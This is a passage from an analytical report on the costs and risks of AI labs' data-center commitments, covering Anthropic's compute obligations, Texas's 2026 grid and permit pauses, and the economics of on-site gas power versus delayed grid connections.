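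Nscale already gives some reason for concern. *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the company filed to go public in September. In October, Microsoft reduced its own deal with Nscale because of power delays. Elon Musk wrote that month that lenders had almost stopped financing companies that depend on AI data centers for their revenue. Musk is not a neutral source, because his company SpaceX competes with those companies, but Anthropic's own warning points to the same danger.

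### The cost of running short

Anthropic's third-quarter results give some idea of the cost of having too little capacity under long contracts. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, about half of its computing bill for the quarter. Much of this probably went to SpaceX. Anthropic said the short-term capacity cost "significantly more" than comparable computing under its multi-year contracts, but did not say by how much. If the premium was 50%, Anthropic paid about $1.7 billion extra that quarter.

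Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Computing costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. But the headline gives short-term computing too much of the blame, because the third quarter also included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

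Anthropic plans to replace short-term computing rentals with cheaper capacity as its dedicated sites open. If one of those sites opened late, the company would have to keep renting at the higher price or turn customers away.

### If customers leave

Kahn mainly worries that Anthropic's customers have made much weaker commitments than Anthropic has. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic owes more than six times that for computing and infrastructure in the year to September 2027.

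Anthropic can pay for that first year. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, almost twice the $70.7 billion due, before counting any money from its planned share sale. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level for a year, it would total about $68 billion, which would nearly cover the bill but leave nothing for staff or other costs.

The years after that are harder to pay for. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, Anthropic expects to owe about $381 billion, or $117 billion a year. If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year and all of it went to computing, Anthropic would be short by $49 billion a year and would use up its September cash in less than three years. This is a crude test, since some conditional contracts would probably lapse and Anthropic could raise more money, but it means Anthropic cannot afford to stop growing for long.

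Anthropic would need about $200 billion in annual revenue to keep its compute spending at 58 cents per dollar of revenue. That is close to its own 2028 projection, which Parekh gives as $190 billion to $200 billion. The target is ambitious but not absurd, given that revenue grew 47% in the third quarter.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans around growth near the 10th percentile, a level it expects to beat nine times out of ten. EconoTimes reports that Amodei wanted Anthropic to be able to pay its suppliers even if demand disappointed. Its obligations have grown more than eightfold since then. Whether they still fit that plan depends on Anthropic's private forecasts and on how many of the conditional contracts it expects to go ahead.

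The case for taking the risk is that Anthropic has recently erred by booking too little capacity. In the first half of 2025 it spent about twice its revenue on computing, Zinner notes, but a year later it spent 55%, because revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity it had already booked. A lab that had waited for firm orders would have had to rent even more at short notice. Anthropic is also offering business customers lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which would match its income more closely to its costs.

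If demand slowed in 2027, Anthropic could give SpaceX notice and hold off on ordering chips for buildings that were not yet full. An empty 330 MW shell would cost it about $660 million a year at 22V Research's price, which is painful but manageable for a few sites. It could not easily reduce the cloud minimums, the chip leases or the 20-year site agreements. Those commitments would hurt less if customers had moved to another AI lab, because that lab would need powered buildings and might take over some of Anthropic's. If businesses were spending less on AI altogether, few other tenants would want the buildings.

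## Texas in 2026: connection rules that change after sites are chosen

A lab that leases a building for 20 years has to assume the rules for connecting it to the grid will stay roughly the same until the building opens. Texas changed these rules several times in 2026. Between June and September, Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to charge data centers for their own grid equipment, paused approvals of new connections, and then stopped environmental permits. In November, voters replaced Abbott with a candidate who had promised a moratorium.

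### Why labs went to Texas

*Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that Texas has more operating data centers than any state except Virginia and would host about a quarter of the AI infrastructure planned in the United States.

One attraction is that Texas largely runs its own grid. Its grid operator, ERCOT, has only small links to neighboring grids, so federal regulators have little authority over it, and the state's Public Utility Commission can approve a new connection process without a federal proceeding. New power plants can also connect faster than in most regions because ERCOT does not make them wait for upgrades to distant lines. Their owners accept that ERCOT will reduce their output when the lines are full.

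Texas also has plenty of land and gas for on-site power. Oil wells in the Permian Basin, in the west of the state, produce gas as a by-product, sometimes more than the pipelines can carry. The developer Pacifico Energy obtained air permits there for GW Ranch, an 8,000-acre campus with 7.65 GW of its own gas, solar and storage. That capacity would be more than six times the peak draw of OpenAI's Abilene site. Energy Central's *Texas approves ‘largest permitted data center campus’ in the U.S* reports that Pacifico aims to deliver the first power in the first half of 2027.

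These advantages attracted far more requests than the grid could serve. In June 2026, developers and other large users were asking ERCOT for 438 GW, almost 90% of it for data centers (Walton 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). By August the total was 474 GW, more than five times ERCOT's record demand. Anthropic has estimated that the American AI sector will need at least 50 GW over the next several years. Even if it needs three times that, most of the Texas requests will never become data centers.

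### From the June directive to the permit freeze

Governor Abbott's first order to the commission, on June 10, was to make data centers pay the full cost of the electric infrastructure that serves them, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026). The commission also had to start lowering households' transmission costs by July 31.

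Households had some reason to complain about those costs. Texas has traditionally divided them by each customer's power use during the grid's busiest 15 minutes in each of four summer months. A data center that predicts those intervals and switches to its own generators can avoid most of the charge, which leaves other customers to pay more.

The June order did not stop anyone from connecting, and that same month the commission approved Batch Zero, ERCOT's first group study of large loads. On July 24, the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers* (2026) listed what the regulators had done so far: introduced a new screening process, adopted rules to keep large data centers from diverting existing power from the grid, and begun to change how data centers pay for infrastructure. The list gave no prices, so a developer could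 not yet use it to work out the cost of a site.

Ten days later, on August 3, Abbott went much further. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) announced that regulators had to audit every data center in the connection process before any could move forward. Each project has to disclose its tax breaks, its sources of power and water, its cooling system, its effects on neighbors and its owners. ERCOT had planned to tell developers on August 7 how it had classified their projects for Batch Zero but held back the notices.

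The pause was narrower than the announcement suggested. On August 20 the commission let ERCOT keep processing projects during the audit and give them conditional classifications, according to the law firm Pillsbury. ERCOT is checking whether 250 to 300 projects, generally of 75 MW or more, qualify for Batch Zero. Their requests total about 200 GW. ERCOT is also asking for information about the community effects of computing sites of 25 MW or more that have no power yet.

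Data centers already operating are exempt from the pause, according to the law firm Linklaters, and KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) adds that the order leaves out many other projects. A campus that generates all its own power does not need an ERCOT connection, and neither does one in a part of Texas on another grid, such as El Paso.

The research firm BNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centers and cost them up to $15 billion, or about $300 million per gigawatt (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). BNEF published the estimate within days of Abbott's order, before the commission softened its effect, so the real cost may be lower. But the audit did cause delays, as ERCOT said it would approve no large data centers until after the November elections (Inside Climate News, *ERCOT Says Abbott’s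 Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*).

Until September 21, developers could still try to avoid the pause by generating their own power. That day, Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to stop issuing new permits for data centers (The Gilmer Mirror's *Gov. Greg Abbott broadens moratorium on data center approvals* (2026)). The commission handles the air permits that gas plants need and the stormwater permits that builders need before they clear land. GW Ranch already had its air permits, but a developer that had only begun to plan its turbines now had to wait for both a grid connection and an air permit.

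The agency did not apply the freeze consistently at first. Public Citizen and FracTracker, two groups critical of the projects, counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott's order (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*). The agency insisted that it was complying (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). It then suspended the permits, shut down its automated filing system and made builders apply on paper.

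The permit freeze lasted less than eight weeks. On November 13, Abbott's office told the agency that ERCOT had finished collecting information on community impacts, and the agency resumed its normal reviews, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). ERCOT had received answers from 93% of 465 projects. It plans to give the commission its full findings on December 10, and the commissioners are due to discuss them a week later.

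| Order | What it covers | Who is exempt | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 10 directive | Cost of grid equipment that serves data centers | Sites that need no grid equipment | Some rules in force, others still in preparation |
| August 3 pause | New ERCOT connections, with eligibility checks generally from 75 MW and community questions from 25 MW | Operating sites, most small ones, and sites off the ERCOT grid | Conditional processing continues; audit report due December 10 |
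| September 21 freeze | New environmental permits for data centers | Sites that already had permits | Ended in mid-November |

### What Texas requires of large users

Abbott's orders added to Senate Bill 6, a Texas law from June 2025. According to the law firm Troutman, the law created disclosure and curtailment duties for loads of 75 MW or more. Curtailment means cutting demand when the grid operator or utility requires it.

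The disclosure rules are mainly meant to expose speculative requests. A developer must disclose whether it has made a similar request elsewhere in Texas, show that it controls the land, and pay at least $100,000 for the initial study. The fee is trivial for a gigawatt campus. Disclosing duplicate requests should help more, because ERCOT can then avoid planning lines for the same data center in two places.

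The curtailment rules matter most in an emergency. If ERCOT is so short of power that it must order blackouts, utilities must be able to cut off large sites that connected after 2025, along with other customers. Before ordering blackouts, ERCOT can tell a large site with backup generators to run them or reduce its demand. The law also provides for a voluntary program in which ERCOT pays large users to cut back. Under the governor's July list, new data centers will also have to reduce their power use quickly when ERCOT instructs them.

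How much warning an AI lab gets before a power cut makes a big difference. With ten minutes, engineers can save a copy of the model they are training and shut the computers down in order. With a few seconds, they lose the work done since the last saved copy, unless batteries keep the computers running long enough to save another.

### Giving up peak hours for an earlier connection

Texas requires some of these cuts, but a data center can also agree to more of them in return for an earlier connection, as it does under non-firm service. This is possible because some power plants and lines have spare capacity outside the grid's busiest hours.

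*Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, estimates how much new demand existing American power systems could serve if the new users sometimes cut back their power use. The more new demand the systems take on, the more often those users have to cut back.

| Share of the new users' yearly energy lost | New demand nationwide | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
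|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

Most of these cuts are partial. In the first row, the new users together lose as much energy over 85 hours as they would in a complete 22-hour shutdown.

A single campus could do much worse than these averages. Norris and colleagues did not model transmission limits, so a site on a crowded line might have to cut back far more often. For Texas they found room for about 10 GW at a loss of 0.5%, which is a twentieth of the 200 GW in ERCOT's eligibility review. A rare disaster could also cause far more downtime than the average. During a winter storm in February 2021, ERCOT ordered blackouts that lasted almost three days, and a site without its own generators could have been down the whole time.

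AI training can tolerate short power cuts better than many industrial processes, because engineers can restart a run from a saved copy or slow every chip a little. Labs can't easily pause answering customers' requests, but they can easily move that work to another region if they have spare chips there.

Some experimental evidence suggests that partial cuts are feasible. In 2025 the startup Emerald AI reduced the power of a 256-chip cluster in Phoenix by 25% for three hours during high demand. Its software slowed the jobs that could wait and protected the urgent ones. But a large campus has hundreds of thousands of chips, and during a frontier training run most of them may be working on one job, with nothing less urgent to slow down.

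Batteries can cover a two-hour cut, but a three-day emergency requires generators and fuel. Air permits often limit how many hours backup generators can run, so a site that relies on generators to get a flexible connection may need a stricter permit and the controls it requires. Even so, developers are becoming more interested in flexibility as equipment and labor run short, according to Martucci.

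For a lab that would otherwise wait two years for a grid connection, losing even 1% of its computing time is a very good trade. But the contract should limit the number of hours its power can be cut, because without a limit the lab will lose more computing time as other flexible sites connect nearby.

### Federal and PJM rules

FERC, the federal energy regulator, has much more influence outside Texas, but its June 2026 orders on large loads left the details to each region.

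FERC had already given more specific orders to PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator. In December 2025 it required PJM to create new services for data centers beside power plants. One is a temporary non-firm service that a site can use until grid upgrades are complete. Another lets a site reserve less grid power than it uses in total, if the neighboring plant can supply the rest.

In January 2026 PJM's board set out a similar bargain for large users in general. A new data center could bring its own new generation, or connect sooner and accept having its power cut before other customers lose theirs. PJM is short of power plants, so this makes more sense there than only asking data centers to pay for wires.

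PJM needs FERC's approval to change its tariff, which usually takes months of filings and comments. Texas can both approve and suspend a connection process faster. ERCOT held back its Batch Zero notices on the day of Abbott's letter. A governor in PJM's region could not halt the regional process this way, though state officials there still control many permits and the terms on which local utilities sell power.

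### After the November elections

Abbott lost to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa on November 3. Hinojosa had campaigned on an "immediate moratorium on data centers" that would last until the legislature passed new protections. Bickerton reports that she also wants data center companies to hire union labor and stop using non-disclosure agreements.

The legislature's regular session runs from January 12 to May 31, 2027. If Hinojosa takes office in January and imposes a moratorium until a law passes, it could last several months, or longer if lawmakers cannot agree. Her formal powers would be limited. The governor appoints the members of the utility commission and the environmental agency, but they serve staggered six-year terms, so most of Abbott's appointees would still be in office. They followed Abbott's letters without a new law, but may not do the same for a governor who did not appoint them.

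The backlash extended beyond Texas. The energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned data center capacity, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, faces new risk after the elections (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). Anthropic expects the AI sector to need at least 50 GW, about a quarter of that total, so the estimate must include many projects that developers would never have built. Orennia's list of states is more useful to a lab than its total, because OpenAI has a campus running or planned in all three.

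OpenAI's position was unclear in the week after the vote. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reported that the company was discussing whether to revise its capacity expectations for 2027. Two days later, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026) quoted OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, as saying the expansion would continue, though she also had lenders and suppliers to reassure. Both reports could be right, since OpenAI can keep building and still expect less of the capacity to arrive in 2027.

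Nvidia is turning toward retrofitting small existing facilities, according to *US election backlash reshapes AI data center expansion strategies* (Hess, 2026). This could avoid much of the trouble, because an existing building often already has a grid connection, and in Texas a small site may fall below the audit's thresholds. But small sites are much better suited to handling customers' requests than to large training runs.

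Labs could also build more abroad. OpenAI already had a project in Abu Dhabi, announced in 2025, with a planned capacity of 1 GW. But a foreign site still needs power and permits, and American export controls can restrict the chips a company sends there. A lab that gave up a Texas site now would struggle to open a foreign one in time to replace capacity due in 2027.

### Bills, water and air

Democrats and Republicans in Texas fought data centers throughout 2026. The Gilmer Mirror reports that residents worried about an unstable grid, pollution from new gas generators, and water use in a state with serious droughts. Public Citizen called on the environmental agency's commissioners to resign after they resumed permitting before the public had seen ERCOT's findings.

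Some of the remedies conflict. Abbott's proposals for the 2027 legislature include closed-loop cooling and a requirement that new data centers add generation to the grid, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Closed-loop cooling saves water but usually uses more electricity, as it does at Abilene. Adding generation would ease pressure on the grid, but much of it would probably burn gas. Restricting grid connections also encourages developers to install their own turbines, which can worsen air quality for people living nearby.

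A data center that covers the cost of its own connection and buys power all year can help pay for the existing grid, which may lower other customers' bills. Those bills can rise if the region has to build power plants and long transmission lines for the data center, or if its demand raises market prices.

In February 2026, Anthropic pledged to cover such increases. It will pay for grid upgrades through higher monthly electricity charges and work to bring new generation online. Where that generation is not ready, it will estimate how much its demand raises prices and cover the difference.

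The pledge applies directly to data centers that Anthropic develops with partners for its own use. For capacity it leases in existing data centers, Anthropic says only that it is "exploring further ways" to address the effect on prices. The pledge therefore does not directly cover Colossus 1 in Memphis, which xAI built before Anthropic rented it. It is less clear whether the pledge covers New Carlisle in Indiana, because Amazon owns the campus but built it for Anthropic.

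OpenAI made its promises two days after the elections. Slashdot's *OpenAI Responds to US Midterm Elections With New Commitment to Communities* (2026) reports that it published a National Community Compact and a Compute Campus Policy Blueprint. Radar Digital describes commitments on energy, water and infrastructure costs. *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake* (Combs, 2026) notes that the company now calls its data centers "compute campuses".

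Residents cannot easily enforce a corporate pledge unless its terms also appear in a utility contract or a regulator's order. In Texas, the June directive would make much of the pledged spending compulsory anyway. The directive would add little to the expenses of a lab that had already planned to pay for its own grid equipment, but the August pause could still delay the lab by months.

### How a rule change affects owners, tenants and cloud customers

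An owner has to answer ERCOT's questions itself, pay the higher charges, and cover the cost of its land and equipment while it waits. But it can redesign the site, for example by adding generation or agreeing to deeper cuts in power use at peak times. Pillsbury thinks well-funded projects with a credible power supply may benefit if the audit removes speculative requests from the queue.

How these changes affect a tenant depends on its lease. A change-in-law clause can determine whether the landlord or the tenant pays for new grid equipment, and a force majeure clause may excuse the landlord for opening late. Troutman advises companies whose projects depend on ERCOT's dates to check both clauses and their termination rights. Pillsbury recommends making major purchases conditional on passing the audit where appropriate. A lab could use such a condition to avoid paying for chips while its landlord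 is still waiting for ERCOT.

Tenants also have some bargaining power, because ERCOT may ask developers for contracts and purchase commitments to prove that their projects are real. A lease with a well-known lab could help a developer prove this. The lab should therefore negotiate protection against delay before it signs.

A cloud customer has no part in the audit and usually owes nothing for computers the seller has not delivered. The seller may be able to supply the capacity from another state. If it can't, the customer has to wait or buy elsewhere. The customer may not learn that its capacity depended on a site in the audit until the seller postpones delivery.

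## What a month of delay costs, and when faster power is worth its price

A developer that builds its own gas plant pays more per gigawatt in order to start sooner. The plant is worth building if

*C* < *V* × *M*

where *C* is the extra cost per gigawatt, *V* is the value of a gigawatt-month (1 GW of IT power running for a month) and *M* is the number of months the developer expects to save. With 2025 prices and the most widely quoted construction costs, the two sides come out almost equal. The answer changes a lot with the price of computing, which has risen steeply since then, and with whether the lab has already bought its chips.

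### The extra cost of a gas plant

Cleanview estimates that a typical powered shell costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt. Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, told Stanford students that his company's data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt including their gas plants, which is $8.2 billion to $10.2 billion more.

Part of that gap is probably a difference in units. Crusoe's venture in Abilene came to $15 billion for eight buildings, which is $18.2 billion per gigawatt of IT power but only $12.5 billion per gigawatt of facility power, so Lochmiller was probably counting IT power. Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that everything in a typical AI data center except the computing hardware costs $14 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Crusoe's figure is $5.2 billion higher. That difference is close to the cost of the power plant alone, which *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter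 Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts at about $5 billion for an off-grid site with 1 GW of IT power.

The match may be partly luck, since the gas plant at Abilene can power only 30% of the campus. Some of Crusoe's high cost must have come from other things, such as building around the clock. But $5 billion is a better estimate than $10 billion of what on-site power adds to the cost.

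Some savings offset even that. A site that expects to stay off the grid for years can leave out backup generators, which cost about $1 million per megawatt according to *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026). It also buys gas instead of electricity. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about prices and usage, a 1 GW site would spend about $590 million a year on grid power. The gas to generate the same amount would cost around $240 million at $4 per thousand cubic feet, though maintenance would use up some of the difference.

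### What a gigawatt-month is worth

The rent customers pay for computing gives a rough value for a month of delay. Microsoft's 2025 contract with Nebius is worth about $11.6 million a year per megawatt, or just under $1 billion per gigawatt-month. ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026) reports that Nebius signed deals in the third quarter of 2026 at more than $25 million a year per megawatt. That is about $2.1 billion per gigawatt-month.

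Prices rose in more than one quarter. Nebius's second-quarter deals were at $20 million to $25 million, according to Eastmoney's *Nebius第三季度GPU小时价格平均上涨逾20% 短期集群价格超过预留价格两倍* (2026), and Euronext's *Nebius powers past estimates* adds that this capacity was not due until late in the fourth quarter. Older chips also became more expensive, with the price of a one-year H100 rental rising from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

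Nebius is a small seller, and a customer who wanted a whole gigawatt would probably pay less per megawatt. 22V Research puts recent Nscale and Lambda deals at $16 million per megawatt-year, or $1.3 billion per gigawatt-month, which may be closer to what a large lab would pay. Anthropic's rent to SpaceX doesn't show a price per megawatt, because it covers all of Colossus 1 and an unstated number of megawatts at Colossus 2.

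Holbrook and colleagues use a far higher value, estimating that a gigawatt can bring in $100 billion a year from selling access to AI models. At their estimated gross margins of above 90%, a lab could pay back a $5 billion power plant in about 20 days. Their estimate may be right for a lab that is turning away paying customers and would use every new chip to serve them. It is much too high for an average gigawatt, because labs also use their computers for research and training. Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At that ratio, a gigawatt costing $16 billion a year would correspond to about $28 billion of annual revenue.

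Rent overstates the value of an early month if the lab has not yet bought chips, because using a site a year sooner means paying for an extra year of chips, building and electricity. Epoch AI estimates that a 1 GW site on grid power costs a large cloud company $8.5 billion a year to own and run, or about $0.7 billion a month. The last two columns of the table subtract this cost. The ranges assume that on-site power adds between $5 billion and $9.2 billion, the middle of the gap in Cleanview's figures.

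| Rental price per MW per year | Rent per GW-month | Months a gas plant must save if the chips are already bought | Rent minus owner's costs, per GW-month | Months it must save if they are not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $11.6 million (Microsoft and Nebius, 2025) | $0.97 billion | 5–10 | $0.26 billion | 19–36 |
| $16 million (Nscale and Lambda, 2026) | $1.33 billion | 4–7 | $0.63 billion | 8–15 |
| $25 million (Nebius, third quarter of 2026) | $2.08 billion | 2–4 | $1.38 billion | 4–7 |

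At 2025 prices, a lab with no chips on order had little reason to pay for a gas plant unless it would otherwise wait years for power. At late 2026 prices, getting power half a year sooner is probably enough to justify one.

The bottom row slightly overstates the owner's margin, because newer chips cost more than the ones in Epoch AI's model. Nebius estimates that revenue from comparable contracts repays its investment in 19 months. At $25 million per megawatt a year, that implies an investment of about $40 million per megawatt, compared with Epoch AI's figure of $30 million for hardware. The difference would reduce the margin by about $0.2 billion a month.

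Early power is also worth little to a lab that cannot get chips or pay for them. According to SemiAnalysis' *How to price a GPU loan* (2026), the main limit on AI computing was data centers in 2025 and chip production by early 2026, and financing was one of the biggest obstacles by mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) disagrees about financing, at least for the leading labs. It counts nearly $50 billion of debt for a program Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. Both can be right, since Google and Broadcom backed much of that debt and a smaller company would not have had their help.

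### When the months saved are uncertain

A gas plant can also arrive late. Suppose there is a 60% chance that on-site power saves 18 months and a 40% chance that it loses 6, because a permit or pipeline is held up and the developer has neglected its grid application in the meantime. The expected saving is

0.6 × 18 − 0.4 × 6 = 8.4 months

At $1 billion per gigawatt-month, this is worth $8.4 billion. That roughly matches Cleanview's gap of $8.2 billion to $10.2 billion, but easily covers a $5 billion plant.

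These probabilities are assumptions, but the months are realistic. Project Jupiter's pipeline was due in August 2026, but Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027, eight or nine months late. They do not expect the full 2.45 GW until mid-2028. In New Jersey, later stages of Nebius's site have slipped to the first half of 2027. On the possible gain, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues find that developers of on-site plants mostly ask for service in 2027 or 2028, while grid dates often slip toward 2030.

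Each ten-percentage-point change in the chance of success changes the expected time saved by 2.4 months. At $1 billion per gigawatt-month, a $5 billion plant breaks even with a 46% chance of success, and a $9.2 billion plant needs 63%. A developer therefore needs a fairly accurate estimate of its chances of getting a permit, which vary greatly by location.

Federal air rules are based on the pollution a plant would emit if it ran at full power all year. In most places, a simple gas plant must go through the full review for major sources if it would emit more than 250 tons of any one pollutant. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that gas generators with good emission controls reach 250 tons of nitrogen oxides at about 259 MW. Around Dallas and Houston, where the air is already polluted, the threshold is 25 tons, which the same equipment would reach at about 26 MW. A plant big enough for an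 AI campus may therefore have a good chance of avoiding major-source review in West Texas but a poor chance near Houston.

The developer can reduce the risk of delay by keeping its grid application going while it builds the gas plant. If the plant fails, the site can still open as early as it would have with grid power alone. In the example, this removes the six-month loss and raises the expected saving from 8.4 months to 10.8. The extra 2.4 months are worth $2.4 billion at the lowest rental price, far more than grid studies cost. But utilities increasingly require large financial guarantees as well, so keeping the grid application going is no longer cheap.

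If the plant fails, the developer may recover part of its money. Turbines are scarce enough that companies resell their places in the manufacturers' queues, and Holbrook and colleagues found a place that sold for 16% above the fixed price. That market would weaken if many projects failed at once.

### Idle chips and the right to decide later

A late connection costs the most when the chips have already arrived. Epoch AI spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life, including a return for investors, which gives a yearly charge of 24% of the purchase price for servers and 13% for buildings. At $30 billion per gigawatt for hardware and $14 billion for the rest, each month of delay costs $0.6 billion per gigawatt for idle chips and $0.15 billion for an idle building. If the chips last only three years, their monthly cost rises to nearly $1 billion per gigawatt.

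The lost rent already includes these costs, so adding them would count them twice. It covers the profit the owner would have made plus the cost of equipment it is paying for anyway. In the 60/40 example, chips that arrive on the original schedule would add $1.44 billion to the expected cost of the gas plant, because there is a 40% chance that they will sit idle for six months.

Neoclouds have little margin to absorb a delay. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* estimates that renting out a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, leaves an operating profit of only 8% of revenue over five years, and that returns flatten if utilization falls below 80%. Six idle months are 10% of a five-year life, enough to wipe out that profit. If the chip sat idle for a year, its five-year utilization would be at most 80%. Rents have since risen, so margins on new contracts are probably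 better.

The lab can avoid much of this loss by committing to the building first and the chips later. Economists call the right to put off an investment a real option. The standard account is Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). If a company cannot reverse an investment, and will learn more about whether it is worthwhile by waiting, then investing now means giving up the option to wait. The investment has to be worth more than its price plus the value of that option. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel, in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), found that under reasonable assumptions a company may do best to wait until a project is worth twice what it costs.

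For example, suppose a 1 GW building is equally likely to get power on time or 12 months late. If the lab orders chips for the original date, they will sit idle for an average of six months, at a cost of $3.6 billion. If it waits for a firm power date and the chips arrive two months after the power, it loses two months of profit and leaves the building empty during that time. At a rent of $16 million per megawatt, that costs about $1.6 billion, so waiting saves about $2 billion.

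Waiting would save less if the chips took longer to arrive. At that rent, ordering early is better for the lab if waiting would leave the powered building empty for more than about four and a half months. At $25 million per megawatt, that threshold drops to less than two and a half months. A lab short of computing capacity should therefore accept a bigger risk of idle chips than one with capacity to spare.

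Waiting has a second benefit if demand is uncertain. If there is a 20% chance that the lab will not need the site in its first year, holding off on the chips saves an expected $1.4 billion. The lab may also get a newer generation of chips. But chips and computing can get more expensive in the meantime, as the 38% rise in H100 rents shows. A lab without enough computing may have to rent at short notice, and Eastmoney reports that Nebius charges more than twice the reserved price for short-term clusters.

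Some lenders have built this sequence into their contracts. For the sites where Anthropic is committing to buildings before most of its chips, Epoch AI counts $15.2 billion of debt that developers raised before construction, covering 1.43 GW of IT capacity. Lenders will release a separate $34.5 billion of chip debt in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. If a building is late, the vehicle that buys the chips may be able to postpone part of its borrowing. But Anthropic has already agreed to lease those chips, so it has less freedom than a lab that has ordered none.

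### Owning, leasing and cloud with a late connection

The table below compares three ways of getting 1 GW. It uses Epoch AI's costs for the owner, 22V Research's $2 million per megawatt for a leased shell, and rents of $16 million to $25 million per megawatt for cloud. It assumes the chips arrive on schedule and the power comes six months late.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost once running | Lab's cost of idle equipment | Others' cost of idle equipment |
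|---|---|---|---|
| Owned site and chips | $8.5 billion | $4.5 billion | None |
| Leased shell, owned chips | About $8.7 billion | $3.6 billion, or $4.6 billion if rent has started | Landlord, $0.9 billion if rent has not started |
| Cloud contract | $16–25 billion | None | Cloud company, $4.5 billion |

The lab also loses six months of computing in every row. Replacing just 100 MW of that capacity for six months at twice the $25 million rate would cost $2.5 billion, half of which is the premium for short notice.

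Cloud looks like a very expensive way to avoid idle equipment. Over five years, a contract at $16 million per megawatt costs $37.5 billion more than owning, which is what an owner would lose by leaving a full site idle for 50 months. Even at the 2025 Microsoft price, the difference equals about 21 months of idleness. Epoch AI's model is based on a large cloud company's borrowing costs and chips that are no longer the newest, so a lab would save less by owning than these figures imply.

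Protection from delay is therefore a poor reason, by itself, for a lab to pay cloud prices. Paying them makes more sense when the lab cannot raise $44 billion for each gigawatt, or when the cloud capacity already has power, since owning a site with no power until 2030 would save the lab nothing in 2027.

Leasing is a reasonable compromise if rent starts only when the building has power. At Lake Mariner, one of the sites for Anthropic, the developer TeraWulf receives rent only as it delivers each building. The project has $3.2 billion of debt at 7.75%, so a delay to the whole 378 MW would cost about $21 million a month in interest. That interest gives TeraWulf a strong reason to press the utility, but idle chips in those buildings would cost far more, roughly $230 million a month.

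On-site power can worsen the division of risk. Holbrook and colleagues describe projects where the customer signs one contract for the building and another for the power plant, as at some of Oracle's Stargate sites. If either is late, the customer may still have to pay for the other. A single contract for both avoids this, but developers who include the power plant commonly charge more than $20 million per megawatt to build the site. Companies such as VoltaGrid also sell on-site power as a service, with guaranteed capacity and uptime.

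### The dispute over on-site power

SemiAnalysis argues that on-site gas has become a standard way to power large AI sites. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding equipment orders for AI sites, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026. They also count 22 manufacturers with large orders, up from 12 a year earlier. Microsoft signed for more than 5 GW during 2026. Google, which had been the most reluctant of the big companies, is installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines in Armstrong County, Texas.

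This argument relies on a forecast that the US grid will have no spare capacity by 2027. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect data centers to add 21 GW of demand in the United States in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. They expect new power plants to add only about 15 GW a year of firm capacity (output that planners can count on when supply is tightest), and other customers need some of that. They therefore forecast that on-site plants will power well over half of new data centers from 2028.

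Their case also depends on who controls the date. Utilities often miss the dates they promise without owing a penalty, whereas an on-site supplier usually owes one if it is late. In the model, a more reliable date is worth money even if it is no earlier, because the lab can time its chips to arrive when the power does.

Labs also tolerate more outages than they used to. Meta targets only about 99% uptime at many of its own AI data centers. At a rent of $16 million per megawatt per year, losing 1% of the year's hours costs about $160 million per gigawatt, which is small if the plant opens months sooner.

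Cleanview, however, argues that building power plants has been slower and more expensive than OpenAI's partners expected. It notes that Amazon's grid-powered campus in Indiana passed 1 GW well before Abilene did. It also counts 6.8 GW of on-site generation in development for Stargate, using designs it describes as unproven above a few dozen megawatts.

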